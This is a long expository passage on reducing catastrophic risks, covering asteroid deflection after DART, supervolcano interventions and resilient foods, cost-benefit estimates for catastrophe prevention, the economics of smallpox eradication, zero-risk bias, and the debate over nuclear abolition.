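In September 2022 NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft of about half a tonne into Dimorphos, an asteroid 160 metres across, at roughly 22,500 kilometres an hour. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, which made it possible to measure even a tiny push. A head-on collision would slow Dimorphos and drop it into a smaller orbit that took less time to complete. Astronomers could time the orbit from the Earth by watching the pair dim whenever one passed in front of the other. Neither asteroid was on course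 for the Earth.

NASA had set 73 seconds as the smallest change in the orbital period that would count as success. The impact shortened the period by about 32 minutes, from 11 hours and 55 minutes. Much of the push came from debris, because rock flying off the surface drives the asteroid the other way. Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum transfer from the DART mission kinetic impact on asteroid Dimorphos*, estimated that the asteroid received between 2.2 and 4.9 times the spacecraft's momentum. The range is wide because nobody had measured the asteroid's mass. ESA reported that Hera, a European spacecraft that should help narrow this range, was taking images of Dimorphos and the asteroid it orbits by the end of October 2026.

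The impact changed the speed of Dimorphos by only about 2.7 millimetres per second, but a small change adds up over time. If a push along an asteroid's path changes its speed by Δv, then after a time t the asteroid is out of place by roughly

3 × Δv × t

The factor of 3 appears because the push also changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun. A push of 2.7 millimetres per second moves the asteroid about 2,600 kilometres in ten years. Moving it by the Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometres, takes about 25 years. So a spacecraft like DART could protect the Earth from an asteroid of this size only with decades of warning. With less warning, we would need a heavier spacecraft or several spacecraft.

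Large asteroids are much harder to deflect. An asteroid ten times as wide as Dimorphos has about a thousand times the mass, so the same small shift would take about a thousand DARTs. *Как да спасим Земята от астероиди*, a Bulgarian news article, attributes this point to the astronomer David Jewitt. By the same rule, an asteroid 10 kilometres across would need about 240,000 DARTs. A nuclear explosion near the surface could push much harder, but nobody has tried one on an asteroid. Hubble images also showed dozens of boulders drifting away from Dimorphos, so a strong blow might break a large asteroid into many smaller ones. DART proved that people can shift a small asteroid, but that is far from a defence against one that could end civilisation.

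### The deflection dilemma

Anyone who can turn an asteroid away from the Earth may also be able to turn one towards it. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro made this argument in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994), and it became known as the deflection dilemma. Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so somebody who wanted to cause an impact would have many to choose from. Sagan and Ostro feared that building the technology too early could create a much greater danger than the asteroids themselves.

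Ord thinks a self-inflicted asteroid impact, whether accidental or deliberate, is extremely unlikely but may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. If the chance of a natural impact by an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres across is 1 in 120,000 per century, even a perfect defence can remove only that small risk. If the chance of somebody causing such an impact with it is any higher, the defence makes an impact more likely overall.

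One reply is that aiming an asteroid at the Earth is harder than deflecting one away. An asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth has to move by about one Earth radius to miss, whereas one that would pass at the distance of the Moon has to move by about sixty Earth radii to hit. An attacker could look for an asteroid that needs a smaller push, or use a planet's gravity to magnify the push, but would need precise control for years. Other countries could also watch the orbit change and might push the asteroid back. A government with nuclear weapons already has quicker ways to destroy an enemy, and an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity would kill the attackers too.

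These replies apply best to governments that want to survive. They are less reassuring about a group that wants to kill everyone, or a mining company that makes a mistake while moving an asteroid.

The most practical response is to keep searching and to put off building anything powerful enough to move a large asteroid until it is needed. Astronomers would probably see such an asteroid decades before it hit, which leaves time to build a defence, though waiting works less well for comets. DART itself adds little to the danger, because it can barely move an asteroid of a few hundred metres.

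### How often supereruptions happen

A supereruption throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material. The ash would bury the surrounding region, but the global harm would come from sulphur gases, which form a haze high in the atmosphere that blocks sunlight and cools the Earth for years.

Geologists disagree about how often supereruptions happen. *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, 2004) estimated between 1.4 and 22 per million years, or one every 45,000 to 714,000 years. *The global magnitude–frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier and colleagues, 2018) allowed for the many old eruptions missing from the geological record and estimated one every 17,000 years, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000. That is about a 0.6% chance per century, with a range of 0.2% to 1.9%.

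Most supereruptions would probably not end humanity. People survived the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supereruption in the next century at about 1 in 10,000. If the chance of a supereruption is 0.6%, about one in sixty would cause such a catastrophe. His estimate for asteroids and comets together is about 1 in a million, a hundred times lower.

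Smaller eruptions are also dangerous. The 1815 eruption of Tambora caused crop failures on several continents. *Huge volcanic eruptions: time to prepare* (Cassidy and Mani, 2022) puts the chance of an eruption at least as large this century at about one in six.

### Cooling a volcano

In 2017 Brian Wilcox and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed cooling the magma system under Yellowstone. Engineers would drill into the hot rock around the magma, pump water through the rock and use the heat to generate electricity. Yellowstone gives off about six gigawatts of heat, and the team thought extracting roughly a third more could eventually make it safe.

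Solidifying 1,000 cubic kilometres of magma means removing roughly 7 × 10²⁰ joules of heat. At an extra two gigawatts, that would take about 11,000 years, even if no new heat arrived from below. Drilling in the wrong place could also crack the rock above the magma, release gas and set off the eruption it was supposed to prevent.

In *Interventions that may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions*, Denkenberger and Blair (2018) list 64 possible measures, only five of which they found in earlier work. Some would vent magma gradually, some would pile weight on the volcano, and others would disrupt the plume or contain the erupted material. Most are ideas for research rather than designs.

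It would also be very hard to tell whether any of them worked. At Rougier's rate, the chance of a century without a supereruption is 99.4% even with no intervention, so a quiet volcano would be almost no evidence of success. Engineers would also have to choose the right volcano, and the next supereruption may come from one that nobody is watching. Asteroid deflection has neither problem, because astronomers can calculate which asteroid will hit and measure how far a push has moved it.

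### Growing food without sunlight

The alternative is to make people less vulnerable. Monitoring earthquakes, gas and ground movement can give enough warning to evacuate the area around a volcano and would help governments ration food early, but it can't stop the haze. Of the three layers of defence, the best hope is resilience, which lowers *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

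The world's grain stocks would feed everyone for only a matter of months, and a bad volcanic winter could last for years. Governments could store more, but several years of food for the whole world would cost trillions of dollars, and buying it quickly would raise prices for people who are already hungry. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), proposed preparing to produce food in other ways after the catastrophe. People could:

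- grow mushrooms on dead wood;
- turn plant fibre into sugar in converted paper mills;
- feed natural gas to bacteria and process the bacteria into protein.

Farmers could also move cold-tolerant crops towards the tropics and grow seaweed, which needs much less light and warmth than wheat. In *Seaweed as a resilient food solution after a nuclear war*, Jehn and colleagues (2024) modelled how quickly seaweed farms could expand under a darkened sky. They found that production could reach the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months, although people could eat only part of this directly and the rest would have to replace animal feed and biofuel crops.

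Nobody has tried any of this on the necessary scale. The plans assume that factories, ports and trade keep working while harvests fail, and export bans or war could make the plans unworkable. But research and pilot plants cost far less than a global food reserve. The same preparations would also help after a nuclear war or a large asteroid impact, which is a good reason to prefer them to drilling into a single volcano.

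### Matheny's estimate for asteroid defence

Mitigation leaves a hazard in place, so a government has to ask how much of it to buy. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, answered this for asteroids with a deliberately simple calculation:

1. The chance of an extinction-level impact this century is about 1 in a million.
2. A system to detect and deflect asteroids would halve that chance, a reduction of 1 in 2 million.
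3. Without such an impact, humanity would last another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did, with a population of 10 billion. That makes 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life.
4. The system would save 1.6 × 10¹⁶ / 2,000,000 = 8 billion years of life in expectation.
5. It would cost $20 billion, so each year of life would cost $2.50.

Matheny compared the cost of asteroid defence with that of US health programmes, which commonly spend over $100,000 to save a year of life. Even if humanity lasted only another thousand years, asteroid defence would cost $4,000 per year of life saved.

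The assumed cost is reasonable. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* uses a 2010 planetary defence report's figure of $250 million a year, which comes to $25 billion over a century. Most of the uncertainty lies in the value of the future. If every century carries a 20% existential risk, as in Thorstad's challenge, the cost per year of life rises to about $10,000, four thousand times Matheny's figure.

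The cost per year of life saved rises further if only people alive at the time count. If each of the 10 billion has 40 years left to live, the system saves 200,000 years of life in expectation, at $100,000 each. Shulman and Thornley object to Matheny's comparison in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* because a government's spending limits usually reflect what citizens will pay for their own safety. A government that applied such a limit while counting benefits to all future generations would approve far more spending than most voters would accept.

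The search has also left much less to gain from new spending than Matheny calculated. Ord later put the risk from asteroids over 10 kilometres at less than 1 in 150 million. A new $20 billion system that halved this remaining risk would cost at least $375 per year of life on Matheny's view of the future, or at least $15 million per year of life if only people alive at the time are counted. The case for more spending on asteroids now has to rest mostly on the smaller impacts that could destroy a city or a region.

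### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They leave out asteroids and volcanoes and concentrate on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, where they think spending is more cost-effective. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

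From Ord they take century-long risks of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the total is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

or about 1.85% per decade. At least 5 in 9 people would die in such a catastrophe, so an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

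Their proposed programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear arms agreements and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a US population of 330 million, that reduction would save about 181,500 lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million to $16.5 million when it assesses safety measures. At $7 million a life, the programme's benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years.

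| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| 0.1 points, $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% | $412 billion | 1.03 |
| 0.5 points, $7 million per life, 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life, 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

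Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points the better estimate, and $11.8 million is the department's main figure. None of the rows includes lives saved in other countries or by preventing smaller disasters.

The weakest part of the argument is the size of the risk reduction. Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points rests on judgement rather than measurement. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that match the present evidence, and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. A cut of 0.1 points is about 5% of the risk they start with. If the true risk were ten times lower and the programme still removed 5% of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion and the programme would fail the test.

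However, most of the programme doesn't depend on this judgement. About $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs goes to preventing pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than these measures cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, an annual chance of about 1%, so the measures would have to prevent about a fifth of them to justify their cost. It is still an assumption that they would, but people can check it against experience. The nuclear and AI measures cost only about $20 billion together, and on the table's most cautious dollar values they would pay for themselves by cutting the risk by about 0.005 percentage points.

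Another objection is that these prices don't apply to catastrophes. Economists estimate the value of a life mostly from the extra pay that workers demand for slightly riskier jobs, which is different from a danger to everybody at once. *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known*, a blog post on asteroids, points out that the method begins to fail when the possible loss is human extinction, because one could argue that the value at stake is infinite. Shulman and Thornley avoid an infinite value by counting only the deaths of present Americans. In *The Limits of Cost/Benefit Analysis When Disasters Loom*, Rose-Ackerman worries more broadly that such analysis cannot settle who should bear the costs, and she wants governments to seek the public's views as well.

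The value of a measure also depends on which others are already in place. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a pathogen that has a 10% chance of escaping control and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Halving either chance alone cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.5%. Once a government has halved one, halving the other removes only another 0.25 percentage points. A programme that looks worthwhile as a whole may therefore include some measures that aren't worthwhile.

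Someone who cares greatly about future generations may object that cost-benefit analysis justifies too little spending on existential risk. Shulman and Thornley reply that it already justifies the best measures, and that further spending would reduce the risk by much less per dollar. The main exception is a refuge where a few people could survive and rebuild, which would save hardly anyone alive today. They suggest that governments fund refuges according to how much citizens care about humanity's future. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, the budget would be $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough to build extensive refuges.

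## Smallpox, a hazard that was removed

People eliminated smallpox from nature, which nobody can do with asteroids or volcanoes. The disease killed about three in ten people who caught it. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, gives an estimate of 300 million deaths in the twentieth century alone. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

Smallpox was not an existential risk. In the century when it killed those 300 million people, the world's population grew from under 2 billion to about 6 billion. Most patients survived and were then immune, so even a global epidemic had practically no chance of causing extinction. The case is still worth studying because historians and economists know in some detail what it took to eradicate the disease, what that was worth and which dangers remained.

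Disease specialists call the worldwide removal of a disease "eradication". They often use "elimination" for stopping its spread in one country or region, so their "eradication" is closer to what a safety engineer means by "elimination".

### What made eradication possible

The smallpox virus infects only humans. If it had also lived in animals, it could have come back whenever vaccination stopped. The Rockefeller Foundation's campaign against yellow fever, which began in 1915, failed for this reason. The disease seemed to have gone from the Americas by 1928, but cases then reappeared. By 1932 it was clear that a source outside the human population was reinfecting people, according to Miller, Barrett and Henderson in *Control and Eradication*.

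Other features also made smallpox easier to eradicate. The vaccine withstood heat, and one dose protected a person for at least 5 to 10 years. Everyone who fell ill developed a recognisable rash, so health workers could find cases without a laboratory. Polio is much harder to track because most infected people have no symptoms. In Sudan, one type of poliovirus circulated for more than three years before anyone noticed.

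Health workers could end smallpox without vaccinating everybody if they brought the average number of people infected by each patient below one. If each patient infects half a person on average, 100 cases lead to 50, then to 25, and the outbreak dies out. Ring vaccination was a cheap way to achieve this. Workers found a patient, then vaccinated the patient's contacts and the people around them. They could identify patients by the rash, and the disease spread slowly enough for them to vaccinate people in time. They also asked children to report people with symptoms and offered cash for news of the last cases, as Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars* describes.

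In 1953 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed eradicating smallpox, but most delegates objected that the disease was a regional problem and that a failed campaign would damage WHO's credibility. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, revived the idea in 1958. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, agreed a year later but provided little money. An intensified programme began in 1967, when 31 countries still had smallpox and 10 to 15 million people caught it each year. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and the Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

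### What the programme cost and saved

The intensified programme cost about $298 million. Countries that still had smallpox paid $200 million of this, and international donors paid the rest. Miller and colleagues put the annual savings at $1.42 billion. Poor countries gained mainly because their people no longer fell ill with smallpox. The United States had already stopped smallpox at home but was spending about $150 million a year to keep it out. According to the Center for Global Development, it now saves as much every 26 days as it contributed to the programme.

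In *Eradication versus control*, the economist Scott Barrett (2004) puts the benefit-cost ratio of smallpox eradication at about 450 to 1. He counts only the donors' money as the cost, because he treats it as the extra expense of going from control to eradication. If the endemic countries' spending is included, the ratio is 159 to 1, based on Miller and colleagues' figures.

The savings are less certain than these ratios suggest. The total for developing countries is scaled up from an estimate that India gained $722 million a year, but another calculation put India's gain at $150 million. Using the lower figure reduces the world's savings to about $570 million a year and the ratio to about 64 to 1, which is still a very high return.

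### Why the last case is worth so much

Controlling smallpox means vaccinating forever, because children are born without immunity. Eradication lets governments stop vaccinating, but only once the last case is gone, and Barrett calls the money they save from then on a dividend.

Suppose a disease would do $1 billion of harm a year if nobody vaccinated against it. The figures below are invented for illustration. The last column adds up all future costs, discounted at 3% a year.

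| Policy | Vaccination per year | Harm per year | Total cost in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccination | 0 | $1,000 million | $33.3 billion |
| Prevent 80% of cases forever | $150 million | $200 million | $11.7 billion |
| Prevent 99% of cases forever | $450 million | $10 million | $15.3 billion |
| Eradicate in ten years | $600 million, then nothing | included in the $600 million | $5.1 billion |

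If smallpox could not be eradicated, governments should settle for preventing 80% of cases, because going from 80% to 99% costs another $300 million a year and prevents only $190 million of harm. Eradicating the last 1% prevents only another $10 million of harm a year, but it saves more than $10 billion because spending on vaccination also ends.

Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal Disease Eradication*, prove a general version of this result. When eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low rate of vaccination or eradication, but never a high rate of vaccination forever.

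Eradication is also financially risky. In the example, a ten-year campaign costs about $2.1 billion more than preventing 80% of cases over the same period. If it succeeds, it saves about $8.7 billion afterwards. If it fails and governments go back to preventing 80% of cases, they lose most of the extra money. The campaign is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 25%. WHO's earlier malaria campaign cost more than $2 billion and rid dozens of countries of the disease, but failed to eradicate it.

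The dividend also depends on being able to stop vaccinating. If governments in the example had to keep spending $450 million a year on vaccination after the last case, eradication would cost $16.3 billion, more than either level of control. Polio poses this problem because the cheap oral vaccine contains a live virus that occasionally regains its ability to paralyse. A country that stops vaccinating is therefore exposed to strains descended from the vaccine.

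### Reaching the last people and the last country

The last cases of a disease are usually the most expensive to prevent, because they occur in remote places, among migrants or in war zones. *The economics of malaria control and elimination* gives the example of polio in a year with 27 known wild cases. Eradicating it would cost about half a billion dollars a year, or $18 million for each case averted. That money also buys a chance of preventing all later cases, without which the price would seem absurd.

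The last stretch of an eradication campaign can also take decades. Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from dirty water, infected about 3.5 million people a year in 1986 and only ten in 2025, according to Vanguardia's *Así ha sido el camino hacia la erradicación y eliminación*. It still isn't eradicated. Polio, which campaigners in 1988 planned to eradicate within 12 years, also persists, and smallpox remains the only human disease people have eradicated.

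One country can undo the result for all the others. In 2004, local leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano refused to take part in a national vaccination day, claiming that the polio vaccine contained the AIDS virus and sterility drugs. Polio then spread to nine countries that had been free of it. WHO eventually persuaded the leaders to rejoin, but by then health workers had to run special campaigns across an area with more than 300 million people.

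Barrett uses game theory to ask when every country would cooperate to eradicate the disease. In some cases each country would gain from eliminating it at home as long as all the others did too, so governments only need to reassure one another that they will. In harder cases the world would gain, but the last country's share of the benefit would not cover its costs. Somebody would have to force or pay that country to finish, and WHO has no power to force it.

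The smallpox eradication programme struggled for money, although it should have been an easy case. India wanted to be rid of the disease and had tried alone, but it lacked the organisation to succeed. The United States stood to gain about $5 billion in today's value, fifty times the whole international bill, so it would have profited even if it had paid for everything. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) suggests that each rich country hoped others would pay, and that no group within a country gained enough to lobby for the programme. He concludes that success was not inevitable, which is discouraging for hazards whose removal would bring smaller returns.

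### What remained after the last case

The virus survived in laboratories. In 1978 a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, in England, caught smallpox and died. A laboratory in the same building was studying the virus.

By the mid-1980s governments had moved all known stocks of the smallpox virus to two high-security laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The CDC in Atlanta now holds the American stocks, and Vector, a research centre in Siberia, holds the Russian ones. WHO inspected Vector in November 2025 and the CDC in April and May 2026.

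The World Health Assembly once planned to have the smallpox virus stocks destroyed in June 1999, but has put this off ever since. Its 2002 resolution, *Smallpox eradication*, allowed a further "temporary" retention for research. Dawn reported that in 2011 about 20 countries, including Iran, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, demanded immediate destruction, while others, including the European Union, Canada and China, accepted another delay. The People's Health Movement (PHM), an international network of health campaigners, was still calling for destruction in 2024.

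Scientists who want to keep the virus hope to learn how it evolved and how it interacts with the immune system. They also want to be prepared in case somebody else has it. In 2014 workers found six forgotten vials from the 1950s in a Maryland laboratory, and nobody can search every freezer for others. Those who want to destroy the virus reply that researchers already have its full genetic sequence and that manufacturers can make vaccine without it. A review commissioned by WHO concluded in 2010 that the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

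In September 2026 Russia announced that it had registered a smallpox drug developed at Vector (WAM, *Russia registers new locally developed smallpox drug Neokh-14*, 2026). Officials called it effective, but nobody can have tested it on smallpox patients, because there are none. The drug is evidence that work at the repositories can be useful, but weaker evidence that the work needs live smallpox virus, since related viruses still infect people and animals.

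Destroying the stocks would no longer ensure that smallpox could not return. In 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured pieces of DNA. In a 2019 report, WHO acknowledged that synthetic biology had made it possible to create the smallpox virus. Destroying the stocks would still prevent a theft or an accident at the two laboratories. But people can still know how to recreate a hazard after it has been removed, as they would with nuclear weapons after abolition.

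Eradication also left people more vulnerable to smallpox and related viruses, because routine vaccination ended by about 1980 and most people under 45 have never had the vaccine. In Dagens' *Smallpox eradication left an immunity gap, scientists warn*, the biosecurity specialist Raina MacIntyre calls the world's population "sitting ducks" for any virus of this family. The vaccine also protected against mpox, a milder relative of smallpox that spreads from animals to people in parts of Africa. Countries reported 190,683 confirmed cases of mpox and 529 deaths between January 2022 and July 2026, according to WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026). Lost immunity has probably contributed to its spread.

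Eradication made a smallpox outbreak much less likely but potentially much worse. As an illustration, if it cut the yearly chance of an outbreak by a factor of a thousand and made the average outbreak ten times as harmful, the expected harm would still have fallen by a factor of a hundred. Some governments also keep vaccine in reserve, and ring vaccination would still work. The trade-off was clearly a good one for smallpox, but it would be worse for a hazard that somebody could easily bring back and that people could no longer contain.

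### The pull of zero

People also like to reduce a risk to zero when doing so brings no special benefit. Psychologists call this zero-risk bias, a preference for removing one risk completely over reducing overall risk by more.

Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, tested for it with a questionnaire about two cities with leaking landfills. The leak caused eight cases of cancer a year in the larger city and four in the smaller one. Respondents ranked three ways to spend a limited budget. One version of the question offered these options:

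| Option | Cases in larger city | Cases in smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up both sites partly | 8 → 4 | 4 → 2 | 6 |
| Clean up the smaller city's site completely | 8 → 7 | 4 → 0 | 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city's site | 8 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 6 |

The second option prevents the fewest cases, so anyone who wanted to prevent as many as possible should have ranked it last. But 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one other option, though only 11% ranked it first.

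Half of the sample received a different version, in which all three options prevented six cases. In this group, 18% ranked the complete clean-up first, whereas about a third would have done so if they had chosen at random. This suggests that people had no general preference for eliminating a risk completely when the other options prevented just as many cases.

The questionnaire was returned by post by 433 legislators, judges, company executives, environmentalists, economists and experts on hazardous waste. Response rates ranged from 9% among legislators to 45% among judges, and Baron and colleagues say the groups were not representative. Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and waste experts least often. A postal survey also can't establish why people answered as they did. Some may have assumed that a clean site would need no more monitoring,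 which would be a real saving of the kind Barrett describes.

W. Kip Viscusi and colleagues had similarly found in 1987 that consumers would pay a large premium to remove the last of a product's risk. Baron later suggested that people compare proportions when they should compare differences. Clearing the smaller site removes 100% of its cases, which sounds better than removing half of the cases at both. Comparing proportions is correct for the three layers of defence, because their probabilities multiply, but not for the two landfills, because their cases add up. Eliminating the risk at one site can still be the better choice if it spares people enough worry to outweigh the extra case of cancer.

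Once smallpox was eradicated, people could stop vaccinating against it, inspecting travellers for it and treating patients. Whether people can stop such work when no cases remain is a useful test of whether preventing the last case is worth more than preventing the first. In the landfill question, the last case is worth no more.

People could make the same mistake with existential risks. Suppose humanity faces one danger with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each century and another with a 10% chance. Removing the smaller danger raises the chance of surviving this century by 0.09 percentage points, while halving the larger one raises it by about 5 points. In Thorstad's Simple Model, halving the larger danger for this century alone is worth more than five times as much as removing the smaller one forever.

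## Nuclear weapons and the choice between abolition and risk reduction

People could in principle eliminate nuclear weapons, as they eliminated smallpox from nature. Nine governments own all the warheads, and engineers know how to dismantle them. But each of these governments believes that its weapons protect it, whereas nobody wanted smallpox. Some people argue for abolition, which would eliminate the hazard. Others argue for what specialists call risk reduction, a form of mitigation that would keep some weapons but make their use less likely.

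### The claim that only elimination is a guarantee

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). It bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons and obliges all members to negotiate towards disarmament. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In the final document of the 2010 conference (United Nations, 2010), they called total elimination "the only absolute guarantee against the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". The five nuclear-weapon states also reaffirmed an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, but set no date.

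Governments that had lost patience with this process adopted the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (TPNW) in 2017. Its preamble calls elimination the only way to guarantee that nobody uses nuclear weapons again. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to take its weapons out of operation at once and destroy them by a fixed deadline. It would also have to dismantle or irreversibly convert every facility in its weapons programme, while an international authority checked the work. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

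As long as nuclear weapons exist, there is almost certainly some chance that they will be used. Eliminating them may not guarantee safety, because it would protect people only as long as nobody built new ones. Most serious disagreement about abolition is about what would happen after the weapons were eliminated.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

The main argument for abolition is that even a low yearly risk of nuclear war adds up for as long as the weapons exist, as Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* explains. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is about 63%. At 0.5% a year it is about 39%, and at 0.1% it is about 10%.

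Estimates of the yearly risk come from several methods. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, breaks the path to war into steps, as engineers do when they study how a power plant could fail. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) gives his figures for a crisis over Cuba:

1. Events that could start such a crisis, like the American deployment of missiles in Turkey in 1961, happen at a rate of 6% a year.
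2. About 33% of them lead to a major crisis.
3. Between 10% and 50% of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon.

Multiplying these gives a chance of between 0.2% and 1% a year. Hellman left out every other kind of crisis, so the total risk would be higher. But the last step is close to guesswork, because no crisis has ever led to nuclear use.

Other researchers ask people for forecasts. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combines historical evidence with expert and forecaster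 opinion.

The table converts these estimates to a common form, assuming that the yearly risk stays constant.

| Source | Event | Per year | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, low | Nuclear use after a Cuban crisis | 0.2% | 18% |
| Hellman, high | Nuclear use after a Cuban crisis | 1% | 63% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 67% |
| Rethink Priorities | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% | 32% |
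| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | 0.24% | 22% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 5% |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, partly because the figures are for different events. Published US government estimates from the Cold War varied even more, from 10% a year at its beginning to 0.1% a year in the 1980s.

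We can't determine the annual risk of nuclear war from the historical record. If the risk had been 5% a year since 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war would have been only 1.6%, so a risk that high is unlikely. But the chance would have been 44% at 1% a year and 92% at 0.1%, so either risk is compatible with what happened.

*What Are the Odds* (2013) therefore uses Bayesian statistics, in which a researcher starts with a range of possible risks and updates it on the evidence. With so little evidence, the starting point still matters a great deal. If every yearly risk from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at first, 81 years of peace bring the estimate down to 1.2%. Another standard starting point, which puts more weight on the extremes, gives an estimate of 0.6%.

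Hellman replies that an estimate can be useful even if it is wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Governments could safely leave deterrence alone if it failed on average once in a hundred million years, but not if it failed once in a hundred years. The estimates in the table differ, but all are far closer to once in a hundred years.

Some people have also overstated the argument. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, recalls that nobody seemed to think he was exaggerating. The nuclear powers built many more weapons, and no nuclear war followed.

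The risk also varies from year to year. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy later put it at no more than one in a hundred. If most of the danger comes in a few crises, preventing or managing them could greatly lower the century's total risk without abolition.

### Schelling's nervous world

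Thomas Schelling, an economist who won the Nobel prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, asks in *A world without nuclear weapons* (2009) why anyone should expect a world with no nuclear weapons to be safer than a world with some. He thought that advocates of abolition had skipped this question.

Schelling points out that no nuclear weapons existed in 1939, yet scientists invented them during the war that followed, and the United States used them. A government at war after abolition would have an easier task, because it would already know that the weapons worked and how to build them. He compares this ability to rearm to Switzerland's army, which hardly existed from day to day but could exist tomorrow if the government decided today. He thinks the useful question about a country is how many weapons it could build and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first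 two weapons, but he guessed that India might now need only a few weeks to rearm, or less if it kept its staff and supplies ready.

Schelling argues that if nuclear weapons were abolished, a responsible government would keep some fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that makes a bomb explode) for an emergency, and would have to assume that its rivals had done the same. If a major war seemed likely, they would all race to rearm. The winner could bomb its enemy's laboratories before they produced anything, or threaten to use its first few bombs unless the enemy surrendered. Each government would have a reason to start early, for fear that another might finish first.

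Schelling concludes that abolishing nuclear weapons would create "a nervous world" in which the United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen other countries kept plans to rebuild their weapons at very short notice. They would practise these plans and pick out one another's nuclear facilities as targets. Any war could then become a nuclear war.

He also worries about war without nuclear weapons. Major wars happened before 1945, and he doubts that a great power would accept defeat without trying to build a bomb. By contrast, he thought that mutual deterrence, in which each side can retaliate, had kept nuclear-armed states from using their weapons, as had a taboo that had held through some eight wars in which one side had nuclear weapons.

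Part of Schelling's case is now out of date. He compared a disarmed world with the "nuclear quiet" he saw in 2009, when he found no sign of an arms race among the existing nuclear powers and expected large cuts in the American and Russian arsenals. Since then Russia has invaded Ukraine, India and Pakistan have fought each other, and China has greatly enlarged its arsenal. These changes make keeping nuclear weapons more dangerous than it was in his comparison, though they don't make rearmament in a disarmed world any less dangerous.

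### Catching a government that cheats

Bollfrass (2009) replies to Schelling in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, separating Schelling's objection to verification from his objection about rearmament. The title refers to Schelling's remark that he could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in his freezer.

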